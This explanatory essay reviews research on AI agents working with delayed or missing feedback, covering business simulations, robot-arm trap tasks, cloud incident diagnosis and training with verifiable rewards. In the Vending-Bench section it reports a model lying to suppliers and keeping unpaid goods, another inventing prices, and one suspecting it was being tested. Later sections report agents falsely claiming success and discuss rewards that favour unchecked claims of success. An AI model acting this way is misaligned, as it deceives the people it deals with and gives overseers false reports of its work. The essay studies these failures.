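When the agents were given a list of bad habits to avoid, they started with cleaner programs, but in most cases the code deteriorated about as fast as it did without the list. GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Orlanski and colleagues also looked at the histories of 473 human-written projects, where complexity became more concentrated in a few large functions 53% of the time, compared with 77% for the agents.

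Newer models have improved less here than on many other tests. Opus 5.5 passed 28 checkpoints under the strict rule, compared with 16 for Opus 4.7. Astra passed 32, three more than GPT-5.5. By the sample-size formula, reliably detecting a difference that small would take almost 9,000 checkpoints per model, so Astra's lead may be luck. But the benchmark flags 16% of Astra's lines of code as wasteful or duplicated, half of GPT-5.5's share.

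### A year with a vending machine

An agent running a business faces both noise and delay. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine, failures typically began when the agent misunderstood the state of its business. For example, it might believe that an order had arrived early, then get sidetracked or give up. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had runs that failed completely. The models usually went wrong well after they had run out of room for earlier messages, so that limit doesn't seem to explain the failures.

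Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run, and scores the agent on its final bank balance. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Deliveries can be late, suppliers may cheat or close, and sales vary with the weather, the season and the day of the week, so a bad week could result from a high price, a missing delivery or rain.

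The top score has risen quickly, by about $820 a month according to Andon Labs' trend line. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader in mid-November 2026 with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. The best models now use their tools as steadily at the end of the year as at the beginning, so the breakdowns of 2025 no longer hold them back. The better tools for notes and reminders that Andon Labs added in the second version probably helped.

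Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times the leading model's balance. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than having a person play the game.

Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 of the older Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November, with $9,628. It suspected it was being tested and mistook a supplier's closure for a trap. According to 新智元, it also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods, and had trouble keeping track of earlier events.

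Only the last of these problems has much to do with delay. A model can score well on this benchmark by bargaining hard or badly by being cautious, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well models handle late feedback. Like the import job's success rate, the final balance doesn't show what caused it. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with vending machines at several sites, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. To find out that Opus 5.5 had invented its previous supplier's prices, Andon Labs had to compare its emails with the prices it had paid.

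## What agents do when nothing says what is wrong

When the nightly import job goes badly, its report shows a lower success rate but not the cause. The agent can still change whatever looks suspicious and wait for the next report. But most of the job already works, so a change based on a guess is much more likely to break something than to fix the problem.

### Why revising a good system can make it worse

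Suppose 90 of a program's 100 features work, but the agent doesn't know which ones. It reviews the whole program and rewrites anything that looks doubtful, breaking 5% of the working features and repairing 20% of the faulty ones. On average it breaks 4.5 features and repairs 2, which leaves 87.5 working.

Let a be the accuracy, here the share of features that work. Let c be the chance that a revision breaks a working feature, and w the chance that it mends a faulty one. Accuracy after the revision is

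a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

With a = 0.9, c = 0.05 and w = 0.2, accuracy falls to 0.875. The agent is four times as likely to fix a faulty feature as to break a working one, but there are nine times as many working features as faulty ones.

If the agent keeps revising, accuracy keeps falling, but more slowly each time. It levels off when the losses, ac, equal the gains, (1 − a)w, which happens at

a = w / (c + w)

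In this example the limit is 0.8, and accuracy falls to about 0.82 after five revisions. A program that starts with half its features working would rise towards the same 0.8. The agent's revisions therefore damage a program that starts above 0.8, even though they would improve one that starts below it.

If the agent checks each revision exactly and discards every change that breaks a working feature, c is zero. Accuracy then rises to 0.92 after one revision and about 0.97 after five, even though w is still 0.2 and the agent is no better at repairs.

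Without a check, the better a system already works, the more careful an agent must be when changing it. If 95% of imports succeed and w is 0.2, a revision helps only if it breaks fewer than about one in 95 of the working imports. If 99% succeed, the limit is about one in 500. Real changes are riskier than these averages suggest, because changing one shared setting, such as the number of simultaneous requests, can affect thousands of imports.

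In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent formula for models that repeatedly answer the same question. They estimated c and w from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models on several sets of questions. When they changed the starting accuracy, the models still ended up at the same level. With a perfect checker, accuracy approached 100%. The strongest model tested was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old. The formula treats c and w as constant, although the mistakes that remain after several revisions are probably harder to fix.

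### Can a model find its own mistakes?

If models could reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, they could keep c low without any outside check. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues argued that models could not. According to *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), accuracy could fall after a model reviewed its own reasoning. Later research suggested that the main difficulty was finding mistakes rather than correcting them.

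*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares revisions by models with revisions by people. On tasks with objective answers, a model's revision had about the same effect as answering the question again from scratch. This makes sense because a request to reconsider adds no information. It also fits the formula, since a model that answers afresh with accuracy a changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability 1 − a and corrects a wrong answer with probability a, so accuracy stays at a.

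Revision can still help a model that is mostly wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sorted questions from the HotpotQA dataset by how many of the model's candidate answers were right. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of the candidates were wrong, and often did harm when half or more were right, with the exception of one group with about 75% right.

Repeated reflection doesn't seem to help much. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), two GPT-4o models showed no steady gain from up to ten rounds of reflection.

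Newer reasoning models are rewarded in training for working through a problem at length, and they often go back over their own steps. But *FoE* (2026) found that this reflection removed very few of their reasoning errors. When the models produced more solutions after the first, they reflected less often and less thoroughly. They also made more "fake corrections", which look like repairs but don't fix the error.

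Training can improve this. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) describes a method that made models' corrections more effective, though it needs problems with known answers and did little for the smallest models. It may also lead models to "correct" steps that were already valid, which would raise c along with w in the formula.

Most of this research concerns questions that models answer without outside information. An agent can run the program, read its logs and write tests, so its revisions don't have to be pure guesses. Still, the models in Cuadron and Gupta's study were little better than chance at judging finished code, which suggests that newer models also struggle to find mistakes by reading alone.

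A false complaint can make matters worse. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that damage correct work after someone wrongly tells them it is faulty. In one test, an agent that has made a valid bank transfer may reverse it and send the money to an unverified account. In another, misleading notes attribute an unrelated calendar overlap to the agent, which may then delete a valid reminder and announce a false cancellation. A noisy success rate can mislead an agent in the same way. If an outage at the outside service lowers the import job's success rate one night, an agent that blames its last change may undo something that worked.

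### Forty robot tasks with hidden traps

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled test of an agent that knows it has failed but not why. Language models controlled a simulated robot arm in 40 tabletop tasks. After each movement, the agent received the arm's position and pictures from two cameras. It could also write and run scripts, for example to locate an object in a picture.

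Each task contains a trap, a hidden cause that makes the obvious approach fail however often the agent repeats it. In Clear Cover, the agent must sort red and blue cubes into two boxes, but a nearly invisible lid covers one box. In another task, a thin card on a shelf has a weight in one end and tips off if the agent slides it out heavy end first. In a third, one of four similar boxes is an empty carton that collapses under the others. The researchers wrote two control programs to check every version of each task. The one that accounted for the trap succeeded every time, and the one that ignored it failed every time.

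The agent gets no verdict until it declares that it has finished or uses up its budget. It then learns only whether it passed. If it failed, it can try again, for up to three attempts in total. The scene usually returns to its starting position before each new attempt.

Over three versions of each task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt 50.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 47.5%. Within three attempts, their success rates rose to 86.7% and 82.5%. With the same feedback, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went only from 7.5% on the first attempt to 20.0% within three, so success also depends heavily on the model.

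The leading agents can also often fix their own mistakes without outside feedback. In 87% of Astra's first-attempt successes and 68% of Opus's, the agent made a mistake and repaired it before finishing. But both did much worse when the cause of the problem was hard to see. They solved 67% to 100% of the versions in which the arm was misaligned, something had been knocked out of place or the usual grip was impossible, but only 20% of those with deceptive shapes or transparent obstacles and 33% of those with hidden weights or unknown friction.

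### The same failures with more information each time

To find out what the agents lacked, Xie and colleagues collected failed first attempts from eight of these harder tasks. They gave the record of each failure to a new agent running the same model and let it try the task once. They repeated the experiment with different amounts of information about the failure.

At a minimum, the agent learned that its attempt had failed. If the feedback included the measured error, the agent also learned, for example, how far an object was from its target. If it included the cause, the agent learned about the trap but not how to deal with it. If it included the repair, the agent also got a solution that the researchers had tested in the simulator.

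| What the agent learned | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 13 of 30 (43%) | 8 of 28 (29%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Also the measured error | 16 of 30 (53%) | 14 of 28 (50%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Also the hidden cause | 28 of 30 (93%) | 20 of 28 (71%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Also a tested repair | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 28 (86%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |

The researchers had only 15 failed attempts for Opus, 14 for Astra and 18 for Sonnet. They ran each one twice with each amount of information, but both runs usually ended the same way (54 times out of 60 for Opus), so the second run added little evidence.

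Even so, the benefit of telling Opus the cause is hard to dismiss, because it raised successes from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15 in both rounds. The benefit of giving it the measured error is less certain, because successes rose from 5 to 8 in one round and didn't change in the other. Opus did slightly worse when given the repair than when told only the cause. Xie and colleagues think it followed the instructions too rigidly when something unexpected happened, but a difference of three runs could easily be chance.

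Each comparison kept the model, the task and the earlier failure the same and changed only the information, so these comparisons are much better evidence than the contrast between decompilation and the import job. Opus could nearly always carry out a repair once it knew the cause. The measured error is also feedback, and more exact than a simple fail, but an agent can't tell from it that there is a lid on the box.

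Better feedback helps less if the agent can't carry out the repair. Sonnet failed 39% of the time even when the cause was known, partly because it was clumsier. It held on to an object at the first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus.

### Wrong causes and explained-away evidence

When Opus and the GPT agents missed the cause, they blamed a slip of the arm in 51% of attempts and adjusted the speed, force or distance. In another 33%, they noticed something odd but took it to be a normal part of the scene.

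The agents often repeated the decision that caused the failure, even when the result was obvious. After the card tipped off the shelf, Astra and Opus slid out the same weighted end in 10 of 11 retries. After the carton collapsed, it collapsed again on the next attempt 15 times out of 17. In 36 attempts at Clear Cover by four models, no agent removed the lid.

For example, Opus lowered a blue cube into the covered box, and the arm stopped about two centimetres too high. Opus decided the cube had touched the front wall, moved it further in and tried again. The arm stopped at the same height. Opus then let go, looked at the picture and concluded that the cube was on the floor of the box.

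Another Opus agent, which knew about the lid, began with an experiment. It closed the empty gripper and lowered it slowly until the gripper touched something. Then it pushed the lid off the box and put all the cubes in the right places.

On Clear Cover and a similar task with a phone in a transparent case, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by Astra and Opus, the agent had noticed something unusual and explained it away. Agents looked at the scene after letting go of the last object in only 14% of these cases.

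Instructions to verify every goal before finishing raised Opus's success rate only from 0% to 13%, while knowing the cause raised it to 88%. Looking at the picture again helped little because the lid was almost invisible. The agent had to suspect that something was there and touch it.

Some failures correspond directly to c in the revision formula. In the 13 tasks that recorded progress step by step, Opus undid a step it had already completed in 36% of attempts, and Astra did so in about half. For example, an agent might knock blocks off their marks while closing the lid of a box. The agents fixed everything they had undone in at most a third of these attempts, because they rarely rechecked steps they had marked as done.

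### What earlier attempts are worth

Agents learned from failure even when they didn't know the cause. Xie and colleagues compared agents that remembered their earlier attempts with new agents that started each retry with no memory of them. On the tasks that reset, Astra succeeded within three attempts 86% of the time with memory and 62% without, and Opus 79% and 58%. Some of the improvement over a first attempt therefore comes from having another try, but a large part comes from information in the failures.

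A further experiment added the parts of that memory in stages to see how much each helped. It started from 57 failed first attempts by Opus and counted recoveries over the next two attempts. New agents with no record recovered in 14 cases, and those with the earlier pictures recovered in 22. Adding the robot's own status reports raised this to 29. Keeping the whole history, including Opus's commands and reasoning, raised it to 36, which still left 21 failures. Xie and colleagues also wrote a short set of working rules, LEAF-Lite, that improved another model's results.

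### From robots to software

The traffic limit in the import job is as easy to miss as the transparent lid. An agent would have to suspect a limit and test for one to find it.

In software, though, agents can often read the code, settings and logs, where they would find many causes if they looked in the right place. They have also presumably had much more practice at writing code than at controlling robot arms. We therefore can't infer much from the percentages in *LEAF* about how often agents would repair an import job.

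The robot tasks are easier in other ways. The trap stays in the same place, the verdict is always right, and another attempt does no lasting harm. The researchers also knew the cause of each failure because they had put it there. In a running system, someone would have to find the cause before telling the agent.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes similar behaviour outside the simulator, by an agent from late 2025 investigating a real break-in. The agent started with three web directories, spent about an hour and 500 tool calls attacking them, and found nothing. A human investigator searched for other directories with a much longer list of names, found an exposed control page in about five minutes, and got in with the default password. The human had the advantage of watching the agent fail first, but the agent could have widened its search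 at any time.

### A 3D scene judged only by its picture

In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) asked Claude to write programs that arrange a house, some trees and one or two cars in a 3D scene. A person described what was wrong with the finished picture but never looked at the code. The researchers tried three levels of detail in the instructions, with ten runs each. None of the 30 runs produced an acceptable scene.

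The same mistakes kept coming back. In one run, the program checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Since trees and cars stand on the ground, every possible position for them counted as a collision. The program ran out of time before placing the trees and cars, and the person reported them missing. The agent changed the code so that it placed them but no longer checked for collisions with the house. When the person reported overlapping objects, the agent went back to checking everything, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

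Each complaint was correct but described only what the person could see. Missing trees could mean that the program had failed to load them, placed them outside the picture, or run out of time. When the researchers added an instruction to leave the ground out of the collision checks, Claude produced an acceptable scene in all three independent tests.

This looks much like the effect of revealing the cause in *LEAF*, but the evidence is weaker. The 30 unsuccessful runs belonged to groups that the researchers stopped after two cycles of feedback, while the successful tests could take up to three. The most detailed instructions also told the agent to check for collisions with all objects, an instruction that caused the problem if the agent took it literally. And the study used only one human judge and one family of models.

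### Failure reports while the software keeps changing

A larger study suggests that describing a failure often isn't enough in ordinary programming either. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 61 tasks based on real open-source projects in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. In one task, a user wants a drawing program to create connected shapes, then asks for the connecting lines to move when someone drags a shape. The agent might get a failure report that a line stays in its old position.

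When the agents received all the requirements at the start, they completed 40.3% of the tasks. They completed 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received failure reports. Astra's completion rate rose from 59.0% to 68.9% and then 72.1%. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three conditions.

The reports helped, but immediate repairs explain only part of the improvement. After failing a stage, an agent got up to two reports and chances to correct its work, and only 15.4% of the failed stages then passed every test. Reports also came with extra turns, which may help by themselves. Splitting up the requirements also gave the agents more turns, and it raised the completion rate by 11 points without any failure reports.

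When an agent fixed the requirement in a report, another requirement it already knew about was still failing 20.9% of the time. The researchers also retested requirements that had passed, and 11.4% of those failed a later check. The agents had a report of what was wrong but couldn't run the hidden tests themselves, so they could still break working features without noticing.

In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent's own tests either left out a relevant check of what the user would do or checked a substitute. For example, an agent might test an internal function that combines data while the web service people use still runs the old code. The test then passes, but the user sees the same fault as before.

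### Finding the fault in a cloud system

Site reliability engineers keep online services running. When something goes wrong, they have to find the root cause among many symptoms, much as in the import job but on a larger scale. A modern service may consist of dozens of programs that depend on one another. Many companies run these programs with Kubernetes, software that starts, restarts and connects them across a group of machines.

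Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests diagnosis with 59 saved records of Kubernetes incidents, including logs, alerts and a map of the system. The agent has to name the components that caused the failure. It scores zero if it misses any real cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that were real causes, so an agent that names the right component and a wrong one gets 50%.

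When the benchmark came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. Longer investigations weren't more accurate. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30%. Agents that kept investigating tended to add symptoms and other components that weren't at fault to their lists. A later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%. The newer GPT-6 Astra used the fewest turns of any model, about 13, but wasn't in the top three.

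Results from other tests vary with the task and how strictly answers are judged. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that strong models solved well under half of the cases on the original OpenRCA benchmark, which gives agents tens of gigabytes of records. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports that on the benchmark's successor, OpenRCA 2.0, agents named a correct faulty service 76.0% of the time but traced a verified path from the fault to the symptoms only 61.5% of the time. Some of the right answers were therefore probably lucky guesses or poorly supported.

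### Repairs in a running system

Saved records can't show whether an agent's repair would work. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) created 90 problems in running systems and had agents diagnose each fault, then try to fix it. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and the specialist agent Stratus with two models. Depending on the agent and model, diagnoses were correct 38% to 73% of the time and repairs succeeded 40% to 79% of the time. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

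Repairs worked 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one, depending on the agent and the conditions. This doesn't show how much the diagnosis itself helped, because easy problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair. The *LEAF* experiment avoids this difficulty by giving agents different information about the same failure.

Repairs that worked after a wrong diagnosis did so for two main reasons. Agents often knew a standard remedy for the symptom, such as restarting a program, which worked whatever the cause. They could also see that the fault was still there and try something else. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. The running system gave it some of the feedback it had lacked during diagnosis, much sooner than an overnight report would.

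Clark and colleagues also ran the problems with harmless disturbances in the background, such as brief network delays. Every agent then made fewer correct diagnoses, with Claude Code falling from 72.6% to 62.6% and Codex from 70.0% to 59.3%. The agents usually pursued the first plausible fault they saw. When an online shop's front page failed because a setting was missing, neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the program that produced the page. Stratus instead blamed a low memory limit in another program and raised the limit.

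In another problem, someone had changed a database password, so a program that needed the database kept crashing. The agents often blamed a lack of memory. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still concluded that memory was the problem. Like the robot agents, it kept its first explanation despite having seen useful evidence.

The agents had particular trouble with faults that keep themselves going. In one such problem, programs give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, and the retries then create so much traffic that requests keep timing out after the shortage ends. The agents usually found the bad retry settings but almost never the limit on computing resources that made the system vulnerable, because that limit produced no error. No agent identified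 both causes and how they interacted. Some still fixed such problems by correcting the settings and restarting the programs, which cleared the excess traffic.

An import job that retries throttled requests too quickly could get into a similar state. If the agent then sends more requests to catch up, it makes the problem worse.

### Whether wrong repairs do further damage

The revision formula suggests that repairs based on a wrong diagnosis should often break things that worked. There is little direct evidence about how often this happens in cloud systems. *ITBench-AA* doesn't include repairs. *SREGym* checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy afterwards, but doesn't distinguish failed repairs that did damage from those that didn't. For instance, raising the wrong program's memory limit leaves the shop's front page broken but may do no other harm.

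A repair can pass a weak check without fixing the defect. Clark and colleagues point out that a program that keeps restarting everything could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in the original ITBench, because restarting clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. On a real system, the fault could return after the agent has reported success.

*SRE-Marathon* (2026) proposes a more useful measure called intervention risk, which is the share of an agent's actions that affect parts of the system outside the incident or break a safety rule, for example by trying to read protected passwords. It doesn't measure damage directly, since an action outside the incident may do no harm, while a disastrous one may fall within it. But it would at least reveal an agent that changes many unrelated things before one of the changes happens to work.

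Stratus provides some indirect evidence, because it can undo a failed repair before trying another. That should lower c, as rejecting a bad revision does. Without background disturbances, Stratus repaired 78.5% of the problems, compared with 75.6% for Claude Code with the same model, even though it made fewer correct diagnoses. Clark and colleagues attribute the higher repair rate to the undo feature. With the disturbances, Stratus repaired only 61.1% and often ran out of time, but Claude Code repaired 76.3%. An agent also has to know a repair has failed before it can undo it, and for the import job, finding out could take several nights.

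## How training on checkable tasks shapes the gap

During a task, a check shows the agent whether an attempt is right. Similar checks may also have supplied the rewards that shaped the model's habits during training. The model can use what it learned from those rewards even on a task that has no check.

The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* describes an agent with a check as searching for one solution that passes. It describes training as a search for a policy (a way of turning problems into answers) that produces passing solutions to many practice problems and, with luck, works on new ones. For example, a model might train on programming problems that come with tests, then have to work out suitable tests itself from a user's description.

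The two effects lead to different predictions about how much a better check would help with the import job. If agents do badly because nothing guides them during the task, a better check should help current models. If the cause is a lack of training on such work, the check might help little until someone trains a model on it.

### Eight solutions and five tests

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check each result and set the reward, so nobody has to grade them by hand.

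Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the training system has five tests, for 1900, 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2100. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The system tests all eight. Two pass every test, four fail on 1900 and 2100 because they treat every fourth year as a leap year, and two don't run. The system gives the passing solutions a reward of 1 and the others 0.

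Next the system subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each solution's reward, so the two passing solutions get +0.75 and the six others get −0.25. It then makes the model slightly more likely to write the passing solutions and slightly less likely to write the others, in proportion to these numbers, before moving on to another problem. Researchers call this method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) because it scores each attempt relative to the others in its group.

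If the tests have a gap, the same procedure reinforces the mistake. Without the tests for 1900 and 2100, six solutions pass and each gets +0.25, even though four of them contain the wrong rule. A missing test lets one wrong answer through during a single task, but in training it can make that kind of wrong answer more common in everything the model writes later.

A group teaches nothing if all its members get the same reward, because every difference from the average is then zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is

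1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

That is about 90% when p is 25%, but only 8% when p is 1%. So a model learns slowly from tasks it nearly always fails, unless the reward is also higher for near misses than for bad failures.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalised from this kind of training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025). His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is (objective truth), a check takes seconds (speed), many checks can run at once (scalability), the result closely tracks the quality of the solution (low noise), and the check can rank solutions as better or worse (continuous reward).

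Wei's reason is that a model learns through a great many small adjustments. When a task meets the conditions, the adjustments can come quickly and each one carries a lot of information. (His "noise" is broader than random variation in the verdict, since it also covers a test that passes the same bad work every time.)

| Condition | Matching one function | Import job, real service | Import job, simulated service |
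|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | The bytes match or they don't | Yes, once someone defines a correct import | The same |
| Speed | Seconds | One night | Perhaps minutes |
| Scalability | Many copies at once | Attempts compete for one traffic limit | Many copies at once |
| Low noise | Same verdict every time | The rate moves from night to night | As steady as the designer makes it |
| Continuous reward | A match score, sometimes misleading | The success rate | The success rate |

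The import job already has a continuous reward, and people could agree on what counts as correct after settling a few questions, such as whether the job should copy a malformed date or repair it. Its problems are speed, scale and noise. Training a model on 1,000 versions of the job, with eight attempts at each, would take almost 22 years at one night per attempt. Running the attempts side by side wouldn't work, because they would use up the same traffic limit and cause each other's failures.

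A simulated service could solve all three problems, which fits Wei's point that preparation can make a task easier to check. But the model would learn only from what the simulation contains. A model that practised against the company's existing stand-in, which has no traffic limit, would learn that forty simultaneous requests are harmless.

The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. A list of popular benchmarks is therefore unlikely to contain a counterexample, even if the law is false.

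Easy checking isn't enough for a model to learn a task, because the check must also show whether the model is making progress. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair of factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them. But a wrong guess gives almost no information about the right factors, so a model could practise on such numbers forever without getting a reward. Wei's law excludes problems that are impossible to solve, and his fifth condition covers part of this objection.

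### When the answer arrives months later

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and machines forecast events. It was the first time an AI had won the seasonal cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The AI systems did this even though forecasting seems to fail Wei's speed condition completely. If a model gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election in three months, nobody can grade that forecast today.

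Human forecasters haven't fallen far behind bots, if they have at all. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be chance. Four of the professionals individually beat every bot. But in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

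Waiting for events to happen would make training too slow, so researchers use events that have already happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) picked a date, gathered news articles published up to then, and had software write yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A separate model with access to later news determined the answers. The events took place after the forecasting model's original training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the outcomes.

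The model made four forecasts for each question. Its reward for each was the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose an event happened and the four forecasts gave it 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%. Their scores are −0.11, −0.36, −0.69 and −1.61, with an average of −0.69. Subtracting the average gives the 90% forecast +0.59 and the 20% forecast −0.92.

A model that exaggerates its confidence can score well on one question by luck, but it scores worse on average over many questions. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a model that always assigns them a 70% probability averages −0.61, while one that always assigns 90% averages −0.76.

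Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 such questions, then tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. The model scored 0.247 before training and 0.179 afterwards. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts by the untrained model improved its score only to 0.239, so extra attempts at the time of use helped much less than training did.

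The choice of questions also matters. *Curating the Future* found that training models directly on questions generated from the news made them worse, but that careful selection made the questions useful for training.

It isn't clear how much this kind of training contributed to the Metaculus Cup result. The winner was Mantic, a London start-up, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent. Before the cup, Mantic wrote in a guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, that the most successful approach in tournaments had been to combine a general model with software that gathers information for each question. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast, and it was exploring whether doing so would help. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting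 Agenda*, also describes the leading systems as mostly specialised harnesses, and puts general models only about six months behind them.

In either case, the systems forecast well although they learn the outcome only afterwards. So late feedback during use doesn't prevent good work if the model acquired the skill earlier, from past questions or general training. But the agent running the import job has to find the cause of a failure and change something, whereas a forecaster can stop once it has given a probability.

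Old records are also less useful for training a model to make repairs than to make forecasts. A forecast on a website hardly affects an election, so one recorded result can score any forecast. A change to the import job affects the outcome, so the log of a night with forty simultaneous requests doesn't show what would have happened with twenty. A company could use past incidents to train a model in diagnosis, because the model's answer doesn't change the cause. To train it in repair, the company would need a system that responds to what the model does.

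### One score for a hundred decisions

A model learns slowly from an outcome that comes at the end of a long task, even when that outcome is already known. Basic GRPO gives the same credit to everything the model wrote in an attempt. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and one of them, raising the traffic, ruins the result. Training on that failure makes all 100 actions a little less likely, including the 99 that were fine. The good actions also appear in successful attempts, so the undeserved penalty cancels out over time. This is the same credit-assignment problem that the agent faced with six pending changes, but it occurs during training.

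The sample-size formula from the import job gives a rough idea of how long that takes. If one choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 380 attempts with each option. If it raises the chance only to 51%, it takes about 39,000. Training learns about many choices at once and doesn't have to establish the value of each separately, but the same noise affects its adjustments. Long attempts also use more compute, but a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information however long the attempt took.

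One remedy is to get several training signals from each outcome. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that searches old news, reads articles and gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. The agent forecasts the same event on several dates, using the news available by then, and each forecast gets its own score against the final outcome.

The researchers compared this with training on one date per event. Both versions used the same 1,028 events and made the same number of attempts at each training step, but the extra dates turned those events into 3,965 separate exercises. On new questions, the Brier score fell from 0.668 with one date to 0.626 with several, and the share of correct top answers rose from 47.2% to 50.5%. These questions can have more than two answers, and the scale is different; spreading the probability evenly scores 0.771. The model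 scored 0.731 before this training, so the extra dates account for about 40% of the total improvement. They lowered the score most, by 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, and least, by 0.017, for those made within three days of it.

The 95% intervals around the two overall scores overlap, but both models answered the same questions, so the evidence of a real difference is stronger than the overlap suggests. Some of the gain may come from more varied practice.

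Within each forecast, all the searches and reasoning still share one score, and this seems to matter. Ye and colleagues gave the articles that the trained and untrained agents had found to several models that couldn't search for themselves. These models' Brier scores were 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained agent's articles than with the untrained agent's. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. So training improved the last step, turning evidence into a probability, much more than it improved the search. The search may also have had less room for improvement.

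In another version, the agent kept a notebook and carried it from one date to the next, but the score was slightly worse, at 0.630. Ye and colleagues suggest that the notes didn't help because each date had its own reward. If a note written in April improved a forecast in May, the May forecast got the reward and the decision to write the note got none. An agent that adds useful logging to the import job would also get no reward for it, because the benefit comes weeks later, during some other repair.

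### Does training teach agents that running code is finished code?

Agents often declare a task finished once their code runs, as they did with the purchases in Odoo. They may have learned this in training, where programs that ran and passed the tests earned the reward.

A pass-or-fail reward creates some incentive to claim success without checking. An agent that fails gets zero whether it admits the failure or claims success, and if its code would already pass, further checking doesn't raise the reward. The log score, by contrast, penalizes forecasters who sound surer than the evidence allows.

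But there is also a good argument for the opposite effect. An agent that can't see the tests gets more reward if it looks for mistakes before it stops. *Rethinking Verifiability* similarly argues that RLVR encourages models to recognise wrong solutions and back out of them. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on how strict the checks were in training. An agent would learn to stop early if they accepted nearly anything that ran, and to keep looking for mistakes if they were strict.

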